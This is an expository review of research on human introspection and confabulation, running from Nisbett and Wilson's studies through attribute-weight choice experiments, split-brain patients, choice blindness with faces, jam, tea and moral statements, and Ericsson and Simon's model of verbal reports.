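In another study, 75 male students read about a planned experiment and predicted how strong an electric shock they would accept. Some read an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance had no effect on the predictions, but most of the students who had read it said it did, and more than 80% of those said it had raised their predictions. Students who had not read it tended to say, also wrongly, that it would have raised theirs.

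Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared source than shared correct answers. Two people who correctly say it is raining may each have looked out of the window, but if they both say so on a dry day, they have probably heard the same forecast. The mistakes that participants and outsiders shared in these studies therefore support the claim that both groups relied on causal theories.

Another possible shared source is demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what the experimenter expects. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data do not hold up when these hints are analysed, and that comparing participants with observers is a confounded test of access. A written description of an experiment can contain the same hints as the experiment itself. A student may have felt that he was supposed to find an assurance about permanent damage reassuring,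 whether he had read it before making his prediction or only heard about it afterwards. Demand characteristics explain the bystanders' denials less naturally, though Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants and outsiders may both have wanted to deny that something so trivial could stop them from helping.

### The job applicant

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment in which people should be right about some influences on their judgments and wrong about others. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive, whether it credited her with superb academic results, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

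Readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible they thought she was. Then they said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Outsiders, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked her.

Nisbett and Wilson expected both groups to do well on the intelligence judgment, because people in their culture share clear ideas about what should count as evidence of intelligence, and to do badly on the other three. The correlations matched this prediction. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means one tends to rise as the other falls.

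| Judgment | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The outsiders' predictions about intelligence correlated with the real effects at .98, so the outsiders were at least as accurate as the readers. On the other judgments, they did about as badly as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of outsiders who have a general description of what happened.

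The figures for intelligence are little evidence of where the readers' reports came from, because two sets of accurate reports have to agree with each other, whatever their sources. The figures for liking are much stronger evidence, because the readers and the outsiders were wrong in the same way. But all these correlations are between averages, and each depends on only five factors. They show what readers as a group believed about the coffee, not whether a reader whom the coffee had influenced more than most knew this.

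Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each reader's ratings with her own reports. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reports that the correlations were small but statistically significant. Readers who said that an item had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings for that item. This is compatible with the original result, because readers could have shared a mistaken idea of how spilled coffee affects one's opinion of a person and still have known something about how they differed from one another.

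But a reader could have known this without observing her own thinking, because she made her ratings before she explained them. If she had just rated the applicant as highly intelligent, she could infer that the academic record must have impressed her, as Bem would have predicted. The outsiders could not infer this because they never saw her ratings. The reanalysis therefore indicates that readers had some private information, but it may have been only their own ratings, which anyone who saw them could have used in the same way.

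A later version of the experiment shows that the accuracy of people's self-reports means little without a group of outsiders for comparison. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, gave a similar file to 96 business students and varied the academic record, the coffee and the accident. They told half the students to form an impression of the applicant and the other half to memorise as many details as they could. Reported and real effects correlated at .25 among the students forming an impression and at .97 among those memorising details.

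The reports of the students forming an impression correlated at .85 with the real effects on the *memorisers*, so those students described other people's judgments much better than their own. The memorisers' accuracy about themselves is therefore not strong evidence that they had access to their own judgments. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the memorisers formed no opinion while reading. When they had to judge the applicant, they worked out their answers from the facts they remembered, using common beliefs about what an accident or a good academic record shows about a person. Their explanations would then have been accurate because they used the same beliefs.

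### Many judgments by the same person

Several critics of the early studies thought each participant should make many judgments, so that researchers could calculate what influenced that person. In White's 1980 study, people rated how much they liked 32 imaginary characters, each described by four pieces of information. People who explained each rating immediately were more accurate about some of the traits than people who gave their explanations a week later. When White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, the difference disappeared.

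Nisbett and Lee Ross objected that this method gives participants extra evidence, since someone who rates 32 characters may notice that she keeps giving low marks to the boastful ones. They also thought the older method was closer to ordinary life, in which people meet a warm teacher or a cold one, and never two teachers who differ only in warmth. The first objection is good, but a researcher can meet it by giving outsiders the same evidence.

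Peter Wright and Peter Rip used outsiders who knew the participants well. In their 1981 study, 140 high school students and their parents ranked 32 hypothetical colleges that differed in five respects. Each family member then rated how desirable they had found each feature and estimated the other two members' ratings. People were significantly more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them. In a second experiment, people who had relied heavily on features that others tend to ignore were less accurate than people who had relied on more conventional ones, as one would expect if they were partly using a causal theory. But people in that experiment were still more accurate than outsiders when they tried to be.

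Studies of mood gave the opposite result. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women estimated how much each one had affected their mood. Their estimates differed greatly from the weights the researchers calculated from the daily records, and were almost identical to the estimates of outsiders. Wilson and two colleagues later found similar results.

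MacCoun thought the reason for the discrepancy was not obvious. One possibility is that students have to consult the information about each college to rank it, whereas people don't have to consider the weather for it to affect their mood. If so, people may know more than outsiders about influences they deliberately took into account, but not about other influences.

### A hundred choices

Morris and colleagues tested people on influences they had to consider. In their five studies, 723 people made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen. In two studies the deciders chose between imaginary homes to rent. In another they chose between real films, and afterwards had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Each decider made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each.

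The researchers describe a person's choices partly by attribute weights. A weight is a number from −1 to 1 that represents how strongly an attribute counts for or against an option. In the fullest version of the model, a person values an option by multiplying its score on each attribute by the weight of that attribute and adding up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the option's score, between 0 and 1. The model then converts the difference in value between options A and B into a probability of choosing A:

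P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The number β represents how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher value. A computer searches for the weights and β that best fit all 100 choices.

Many people do not weigh everything up in this way, so the researchers also considered three shortcuts. A person may decide using a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or consider which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible rules, including the full calculation. Only 40% of the deciders used the full calculation. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, so they had probably misjudged how well people knew their own choices.

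To illustrate the scoring, suppose the woman with the flat has made 100 choices among options with four attributes. She and someone who watched her choose have both estimated how much weight she gives each attribute.

| Attribute | Weight fitted to her choices | Her report | Observer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Light | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
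| Size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her report correlates with the fitted weights at 0.91 and the observer's at 0.49, so she has an advantage of 0.42. The observer saw how much the rent mattered, but he underestimated the light and assumed that she cared about size because most people do. Despite the high correlation, she put light ahead of rent, so if a friend asked for her main reason, she would name the wrong one.

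The same weights can also lead to different choices under different rules. Suppose one flat scores 0.2 for low rent and 0.6 each for light, quiet and size, while another scores 0.9 for low rent and 0.5 for each of the others. If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, the flats' values are 0.76 and 1.22, so she takes the second. If she considers only which flat is better on each attribute, the first gets the weights for light, quiet and size, which add up to 1.0, and the second gets only the 0.8 for rent, so she takes the first. Over 100 choices, differences like this allow the computer to estimate which rule a person used.

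### How well the deciders did

The deciders' reports correlated with their fitted weights at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. A person who reported exactly half of every weight would still have a correlation of 1, so Morris and colleagues also calculated the average gap between the reported and fitted weights, which was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

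People did less well at naming their rule. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% identified it correctly, and in the study of films 47% did, while guessing would be right one time in six. So more than half the deciders in every study got at least part of their rule wrong. Errors in the fitting probably do not explain all of these mistakes, because the same procedure identified the right shortcuts for over 80% of the artificial deciders the researchers tested it on.

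Accuracy also varied widely, from perfect to worse than chance. Neither tests of attention and reasoning nor questionnaires on which people rated their own capacity for insight predicted who would do well. People who feel that they understand their choices may therefore be no better than others at describing them.

The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three gave the highest prediction, 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the rules, however, was almost exactly right, at 36%.

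These experts underestimated the deciders, but that does not show that the deciders had access to their own thinking. To test for such access, the researchers compared the deciders with the observers. Each observer saw all 100 choices of one decider, pressed the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. The observers earned more money for more accurate answers, while the deciders earned nothing extra for accuracy.

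The deciders still did better than the observers, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They were also more likely to name the right rule, although their advantage in the film study was not statistically significant on one of the other measures of rule accuracy. These differences imply that observers scored about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. For homes, the observers therefore did better than the experts had expected the deciders to do. Without observers for comparison, a correlation of 0.63 among deciders would have looked like strong evidence of introspection.

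This is a harder test than the one Nisbett and Bellows used. Their outsiders had one-line descriptions and predicted how they themselves would react, while these observers had seen one person make 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would in general be neither more nor less accurate than observers, but that was wrong for choices of this kind.

### What the deciders might have known

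Some of the deciders' extra information may have been about their own behaviour. Observers waited seven seconds before each choice and then learned which option the decider chose. They did not see whether she hesitated or which row of the table she looked at first. If she noticed that she kept looking back at the rent and concluded that it mattered to her, she was inferring her weights from behaviour a camera could have recorded, as Bem described.

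A decider might also have remembered an intention. About half the deciders in the first two studies, and 15% in the film study, relied on a single attribute. Someone who decides after a few pairs always to take the cheaper home can later report that only rent mattered, because she remembers that decision, even if she did not observe herself carrying it out. Nisbett and Wilson would have counted this as knowledge of contents, but if she kept to her decision, it is also knowledge of the real cause.

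People who decided on a single attribute raised the average, since each could get a perfect correlation by naming that attribute. Without them the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The correlations also fell only slightly when the researchers left out attributes that people said they had ignored. But people who consider several attributes can also have an intention, such as finding somewhere cheap and quiet, so leaving out those who used only one does not remove everyone who was remembering a plan.

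The deciders may also have known their lasting tastes, like the Manhattan resident who expects to give up space for location. If people of similar backgrounds have similar ideas about their own preferences, observers who resembled their decider demographically should have been more accurate. Morris and colleagues found that demographic similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in observers' accuracy. Deciders with more experience of choosing homes or films should have had more memories to draw on, but they were no more accurate about their choices than other deciders.

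These checks are evidence against some theories that people of the same background would share. They are much weaker evidence against purely personal knowledge, because two women of the same age, race and income can easily differ about traffic noise. The relatives in Wright and Rip's study are a better comparison, since parents know a good deal about their children's tastes and were still less accurate than the children. But as MacCoun describes that study, the relatives had only their long history with the person to go on, while the observers in the study by Morris and colleagues had only the choices. An outsider with both would be a much stronger competitor. It would also help to ask deciders for their weights before they began choosing. If those weights predicted their choices as well as the weights they gave afterwards, the deciders would not have needed to learn anything from the choosing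 itself.

### Attention and tidy lists

The deciders knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. Nisbett and Wilson had explicitly left open what people could report if alerted in this way. The new results therefore do not show that shoppers or students without such a warning knew more than they seemed to. The instruction could also have changed the choices, because a person who is monitoring how she chooses may prefer a rule that is simple enough to keep track of.

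MacCoun had tested such an instruction in 1983. People evaluated 32 characters from lists of traits. A third of the participants thought out loud, a third were told to attend carefully to the task, and a third got no instructions beyond the task itself. Their reports were significantly more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. This makes it less likely that the instruction explains the deciders' success, though a single null result can't exclude a modest benefit. The study also didn't directly test whether training can improve introspection.

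The tables of attributes are a more serious limitation. They listed every influence the researchers later asked about, so nobody had to think of kitchen quality, for example, as a possible influence. The attributes were also all sensible things to care about in a home or a film, so the studies did not test whether deciders could identify an unlikely influence, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

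The layout of the tables could have had such an influence. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes on every trial, so no attribute could get a high weight merely because it was always at the top. But people may still have given extra weight to whatever was in the top row. The model had no weight for row position, and nobody asked the deciders about it, so they could have been right about all nine attributes without knowing that the layout was affecting them.

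To rule out explanations other than introspection, Morris and colleagues propose changing people's choices in a way that is hard to predict, for example with subtle visual cues known to affect such choices, and testing whether people can report the change. A person could not tell from her lasting tastes or from common sense that a cue had made her care more about size. She could still infer it from her choices, so observers would have to see those choices too.

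### Motives that change

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, by Carlson and colleagues, comes close to this test. In five experiments with 2,191 people, the researchers compared how much participants said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Some choices concerned benefits to other people, where participants might care about their self-image, and others did not. What participants said they wanted correlated strongly with their revealed preferences, and in an experiment that included observers, participants described their own motives more accurately than the observers did.

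In two further experiments, Carlson and colleagues altered people's social preferences and found that their reports changed to match. If people had been reciting a fixed belief about how generous they are, their reports would have stayed the same. They must have used more recent information, though it may have come from their latest choices or from guessing what the experimenters were trying to do to them. Observers who saw the new choices and knew about the manipulation could show whether either source was enough to explain the new reports.

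The experiments also found that people whose motives did not match their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. A person can therefore know more about her motives than an outsider does and still describe them inaccurately when she has a reason to. Few people feel a need to defend how much they care about the size of a kitchen, which may partly explain why the deciders in the studies of homes did so well.

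## Reasons given for choices that were never made

People also give reasons that cannot be right when they have nothing to defend. A person who confabulates believes what she says, so she is not lying. Confabulation also differs from an ordinary mistake. Someone who misreads a sign and tells a friend that a shop closes at six had a good source of information, whereas a person who confabulates has no such source but thinks she does. A confabulated explanation may even be true by luck.

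Doctors know confabulation from Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder in which people may describe events that never happened. Others can check those stories against the facts, but they can't easily check a healthy woman's account of why she liked a flat. Researchers therefore looked for cases in which they knew the cause of a choice and the speaker did not, or in which the speaker had never made the choice.

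### Explaining what the other hemisphere did

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. An experimenter can therefore show something to the right hemisphere of these "split-brain" patients without the speaking hemisphere receiving it.

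In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. He stared at a point in the middle of a screen while a picture appeared on each side of it, too briefly for him to move his eyes. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw, and his right saw a snowy scene. He then looked at a row of picture cards and pointed with each hand to one that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Both choices made sense, since his right hemisphere, which controlled his left hand, had seen the snow.

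When they asked P.S. why he had chosen these cards, his left hemisphere had to answer. It had seen the claw and could now see which cards both hands had picked, but it had not seen the snow. P.S. replied at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In a similar test, Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

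Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that explains a person's behaviour using whatever information it has. NEJM Clinician places it in the left frontal cortex and describes it as trying to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons. Gazzaniga thought that everyone has an interpreter, and that much of what healthy people do also starts in processes it cannot inspect. He thought its explanations are usually close enough to the truth that nobody notices.

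The evidence for this comes from very few patients. Severe epilepsy may have changed how their brains were organised before they had surgery. P.S. was unusual even among them because his right hemisphere understood language well enough to spell out answers with letters. The experimenters' question also assumed he had a reason, which may have encouraged him to supply one.

Researchers also disagree about how divided these patients are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether an object had appeared on either side of their vision and roughly where. The patients could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. Gazzaniga and others replied that information could have travelled through the brain's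 remaining connections, or that one hemisphere could have picked up hints from movements the other had started.

P.S. explained the shovel without mentioning snow. His case is good evidence that a person can invent a reason fluently and without any sense of guessing, but it is much weaker evidence about people whose hemispheres are connected. Surgeons had cut the main route by which his left hemisphere could have learned about the snow. His answer therefore shows what someone says without that information, but it can't show that people normally lack it.

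### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to study something similar in healthy people. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive woman in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden one across, so participants picked up a photograph of the woman they had just rejected.

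After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Later papers sometimes misquote this figure as a share of people. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly direct questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped faces. With these later reports included, even those from people who also picked out faces that had never been swapped, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. The researchers named the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

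Most participants explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen. Some of their reasons could apply only to the woman in the photograph they were now holding. A participant who had picked a blonde, for example, might say that she chose the woman for her dark hair. Dark hair can't have been why she picked a blonde, so these are clear cases of confabulation. Other reasons, such as that the woman had a nice face, would fit either photograph. A few fitted only the original choice, as when someone looking at a solemn face said that he chose the woman because she smiled. He had not noticed the swap but still remembered something about the woman he had preferred.

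Unlike participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, who knew what they had chosen but misidentified what had influenced them, participants in the face study lost track of the choice itself. Missing the swap need not involve introspection, because a person could miss it by looking carelessly at the second photograph. The reasons participants gave are more informative about introspection, because they gave them with no apparent sense that anything was missing.

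Johansson and colleagues asked independent raters, who did not know which reports followed a swap, to score how emotional, detailed and certain each report was. The scores did not differ between swapped and real choices. The researchers also asked participants who had missed every swap whether they would notice if faces were secretly swapped in an experiment, and 84% said they would.

### How the invented reasons sound

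A rater might overlook subtle differences, so the same laboratory looked for them with a computer. For *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues collected new reports from 80 people. Some answered in about 20 words. The experimenter encouraged others to keep talking for up to a minute, in case a longer report made the difference between real and invented reasons more obvious. After removing the swaps people had noticed and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 reports about real choices and 163 about swapped ones.

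The researchers expected huge differences between reports about real choices and reports about swapped ones. They counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, pronouns and changes of tense, and measured how varied and complex the language was. They also compared the meanings of the reports using latent semantic analysis, which represents words that occur in similar contexts as points close together. Of more than 30 measures, only two differed noticeably, and only in the long reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words people used about real choices and 7.8% of those they used about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the reports from 2005. With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, and neither result remained significant after the standard correction for this.

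The word counts found more than 20 differences between men's and women's reports, but they could still have missed signs of confabulation. Johansson and colleagues mention that software for detecting lies from people's wording classifies only about 60 to 65% of statements correctly, even though liars know that they are lying. Signs of confabulation could be fainter still, because people who confabulate don't know that they are doing it.

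### Jam, tea and moral opinions

In a commentary on this analysis, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive. A participant who sees the wrong face can either accept that something went wrong with her choice or find new reasons for it, and finding reasons is easier when little depends on the answer. Moore and Haggard suggested testing moral decisions.

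In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked 180 supermarket shoppers in Lund, Sweden, to taste two jams and smell two teas, and to choose their favourite of each. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with one product in each half. After the shopper chose, an experimenter could turn both jars over, so that the shopper sampled the rejected product again while explaining why they preferred it. With each shopper, the experimenter did this for either the jam or the tea.

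Shoppers rated the products as easy to tell apart, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Yet even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they immediately noticed no more than a fifth of the switches. Those who missed a switch were as confident in their choice as those whose products were not switched.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg then studied moral opinions in 2012. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current political issues. The researchers secretly reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged, so a person who had agreed with a statement now appeared to agree with its opposite. They then asked participants to explain their views. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued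 for the position they had just rejected.

| What the researchers changed | Share of changes noticed at once | Share noticed by any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face (2005) | 13% | At most 26% |
| Choice of jam | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| Choice of tea | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| Rating of a moral principle | About a third | About 40% |
| Rating of a current moral issue | Nearly half | Slightly more |

The detection totals for jam and tea include even shoppers who said that the second sample tasted or smelled different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, but did not realise that it was another product.

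People noticed more changes to their moral opinions than to their choices of faces, as Moore and Haggard would have expected, but they still missed about half or more. People who described their moral convictions as strong noticed no more changes than others, and participants missed almost a third of the changes to ratings at the very ends of the scale. Politically active people noticed more changes on current issues, perhaps because they had already argued about them. Some changes may have been missed through careless reading, since a reversed statement can differ from the original by a word or two. Many of those who objected assumed they had misread the statement the first time.

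### Who notices a swap

Researchers have found choice blindness many times since 2005. *Choice Blindness*, an overview from the Lund laboratory, lists experiments on voices, objects that people touched, monetary gambles, and voting intentions a week before Sweden's 2010 election. Other laboratories have replicated the basic result, but how often people notice the switch varies widely.

Some obvious explanations for missed switches don't fit the results well. People noticed more swapped faces when they had unlimited time to choose, but they noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. With jam and tea, however, people noticed significantly more switches between the least similar products than between the most similar. Offering shoppers their chosen product as a gift, which should have made them more careful, made no difference for jam. For tea,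 people who expected a gift noticed 19.6% of the switches, compared with 46.3% for those who didn't expect one.

People can miss a change to their own answer without having forgotten the original. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces, and the researchers then changed three of each person's ratings by three points out of ten. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share they missed. The researchers later told them that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. They remembered the exact rating about 46% of the time, whether or not it had been altered, and their recall was no better for changes they had noticed than for those they had missed.

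People may also notice the swap but be too polite to mention it. Studies have repeatedly found that traits such as a wish to please don't predict who notices, and many participants are astonished when they learn about the trick. But the social setting does matter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer failure between the first and second of three swaps. An actor playing the experimenter fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. The groups had noticed similar shares of swaps before the failure. On the next swap, 44% of participants with the incompetent experimenter clicked a button to report that they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those with the competent one and 13% of a group who saw no failure. By the third swap, the difference between the groups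 was no longer statistically significant.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that people combine an uncertain memory of their choice with a strong expectation that experimenters hand over the right picture. Suppose the face in a woman's hand looks slightly wrong to her, and this feeling is ten times as likely after a swap as without one. If she thinks an experimenter hands over the wrong picture once in a thousand times, the chance of a swap is only about 1%, so she should trust the experimenter. If she thinks he does so one time in ten, the chance rises to about 53%. Missing the swap can therefore be reasonable, even for someone who remembers her choice fairly well.

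The result could also mean that people are more willing to correct someone who has just embarrassed himself. In either case, people's silence is a poor measure of how much they know about their choices. Attention to the choice also matters. People noticed 80% of swaps when an interviewer first guided them back through how they had decided, compared with 33% otherwise.

### Wrong about the choice, or a new preference

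Suppose a letting agent mistakenly sends the woman who chose the bright flat a contract for one of the larger, darker flats. She does not notice, and tells her friend she chose it for the space. She may be wrong about her choice and still prefer the bright flat. Or she may have come to prefer the larger one because she believes she chose it, in which case "I like the space" is a true report of a new preference.

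Several results suggest that people's preferences do change. According to the Lund overview, people who are given a face they rejected tend to prefer it in later choices. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to political questions, then told some of them to explain the altered answer and others only to acknowledge it. Both groups' opinions moved towards the altered answer and were still closer to it a week later, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. This difference would be hard to explain if they had not meant what they said.

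Conversely, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement, and that this too changed their later preferences. People apparently judge what they chose partly from what they did, much as Bem's theory would predict, and their preferences may then follow that judgment.

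The study by Sagana and colleagues points the other way. When participants recalled their ratings, they gave the altered one less than 3% of the time. Counting answers within one point, they matched the altered rating in 9.5% of cases and the original in 84.5%. But they knew by then that the researchers had tampered with some ratings, which could have led them to discard a new preference. They were also recalling an old rating rather than reporting how they now felt. The two readings may fit different experiments, or different moments in the same one if a person first mistakes what she chose and then talks herself into liking it.

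Even if participants' preferences changed, only some of what they say could be accurate. A participant who says "I like her dark hair" may be correctly describing a present feeling. But "I chose her because she had dark hair" is a claim about the past, and it is false whatever the participant now prefers. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence that people don't know what caused their choices than that they don't know what they feel.

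### Whether ordinary reasons are invented too

If nobody can tell invented reasons from ordinary ones, the same process may produce both. Johansson and colleagues raised this possibility in 2005, writing that on a radical reading confabulation could be the norm and truthful reporting "something that needs to be argued for". In their 2006 reply to Moore and Haggard, they more cautiously said their results suggested only that introspection about some forms of decisions may sometimes be confabulatory, and that ordinary reports might also contain a good deal of confabulation.

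Similar wording alone does not establish the radical reading. Participants in the face study held a photograph whenever they explained a choice, so even after a real choice, a participant who said "she has beautiful eyes" could have been remembering an earlier thought or describing something they had only just noticed. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking for the reasons before handing over the picture, then checking whether those reasons predict the person's choices among other faces.

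Some ordinary reports have passed a test of this kind. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, the deciders were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just inventing plausible reasons. The participant who remembered a smile while looking at a solemn face also had some information about his real choice. People can produce reasons without access to their thinking, but that does not mean they always do.

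Moore and Haggard, by contrast, thought people generally know what they are doing, even if they are often wrong about why. They cited work by Itzhak Fried and colleagues, who stimulated a brain area involved in planning movements in patients awaiting surgery. A weak current produced an urge to make a particular movement, and a stronger one produced the movement itself. The patients felt the urge before they had done anything, so they can't have inferred it from their behaviour.

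They also described a patient with brain damage who picked up an examiner's apple, peeled it and ate it, although he had just finished a meal. When the examiner asked why, he said, "Because it is here." People with this condition use whatever objects are within reach without intending to, so his answer may have been quite accurate, although Moore and Haggard treat it as an explanation made up afterwards.

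### Why people give reasons at all

People readily explain their actions, even when they may not know why they acted. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves to others and to judge how well others justify themselves. Giving a reason also commits the speaker. If a woman tells her friend that she took a flat for the light, her friend will expect her to care about light next time, which gives her some incentive to do so. Her reason can justify the choice and commit her without accurately describing how she made it.

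In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that inventing reasons for past actions can also help people plan. People often act from habit, instinct or social custom, which may contain useful information that they have never put into words. By working out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them, a person can use this information when she next plans. For example, someone who has always avoided a certain street at night may decide that it is dangerous and warn a visitor about it. Her advice could be good even if she had never thought of the street as dangerous before.

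The political experiment by Strandberg and colleagues fits the idea that reasons guide later choices, since people who explained an opinion moved further towards it. But it also counts against calling this useful, because the opinion came from the researchers. It contained no hidden wisdom for the participants to extract, and giving reasons only fixed it more firmly. Cushman could reply that such tricks are rare outside a laboratory, but trivial influences probably are not. A shopper who takes the right-hand pair of stockings and concludes that she likes a sheer knit has learned something false about herself, and may pay more for sheer stockings next time.

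Giving reasons may also serve no special function. Moore and Haggard suggest that people explain their own actions in the same way they generally make sense of other events, such as a tree falling because lightning struck it. P.S. had nothing to justify when he explained the shovel, and his explanation about chicken sheds was unlikely to help him later. A choice-blindness experiment could test whether justification is the main purpose. If it is, people should invent more reasons when they expect others to judge their choice than when they explain it in private.

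## Thinking aloud, guided recall and training

In most of these experiments, researchers asked people why they had done something. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people often can't answer that question from memory. The two psychologists wanted to use what people say while solving a problem as evidence of how they solve it. They claimed that a person can report what she is attending to, and often what she attended to a moment ago. Her reports go wrong when researchers ask about something she never attended to or has already forgotten, because she then has to infer an answer.

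This claim relies on a simple model of memory. Whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at a time, perhaps four, and she can put these into words. New items soon replace old ones, but some old ones pass into long-term memory, from which she may be able to retrieve them later. Some operations, such as recognising a face or remembering that 3 and 4 make 7, leave only their results in short-term memory.

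As people practice a task, they carry out more of its steps without being aware of them. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes the program faster but hides its intermediate steps. An expert may therefore be able to report less of her thinking than a beginner can. In a 1935 experiment by Rees and Israel, people who solved a long series of anagrams with the same letter order did not notice the pattern when it was simple, but did when it was more complicated.

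### Three levels of verbalisation

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to what a person has to do to a thought before saying it. At Level 1, she says a thought that is already in words or numbers. At Level 2, she first has to translate the thought into words, as when she describes a mental picture. At Level 3, she has to think further, either to pick out the kind of thought the experimenter wants or to explain what she did. Thinking aloud means saying one's thoughts during a task without explaining them, so it should stay at Level 1 or 2.

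Suppose a woman multiplies 17 by 45 in her head while thinking aloud. She might say, "Seven fives are thirty-five, carry three, seven fours, thirty-one, so three hundred and fifteen. Four hundred and fifty. Seven hundred and sixty-five." This is Level 1 if she would say the numbers to herself anyway, and Level 2 if she pictures them in columns and describes the picture.

If someone asks her immediately afterwards what she remembers thinking, she might say that she got 315, then 450, and added them. She may have forgotten the carried 3, but the rest can still come from memory. After a few more sums, she may have forgotten the 315 too, and could work it out again. Her account would then correctly describe a way to multiply 17 by 45, but it might not be the way she used.

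If someone asks why she did it that way, she may say that 17 is easier to split up than 45, which is Level 3. Unless she compared the two options at the time, she has to think of the reason now. It may be a good reason for her method even if it isn't why she used it.

The wording of a question matters too. If an experimenter asks the woman whether she worked out 7 times 45 first, she can say yes because it sounds sensible, but if she mentions the 315 without a prompt, she is more likely to be remembering it. Ericsson and Simon therefore prefer to ask people for everything they can recall about a particular attempt. They distrust questions about how people generally do such problems, because these encourage people to theorise.

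### Whether talking changes the thinking

On this account, Level 1 reports should leave thinking unchanged, Level 2 reports may slow it down, and Level 3 reports may change its course. Ericsson and Simon found support for this in earlier experiments. In 1973 Karpf asked 40 people to think aloud while they worked out which feature distinguished the correct letter in each pair, and 20 others to do the same task silently. The two groups solved similar numbers of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

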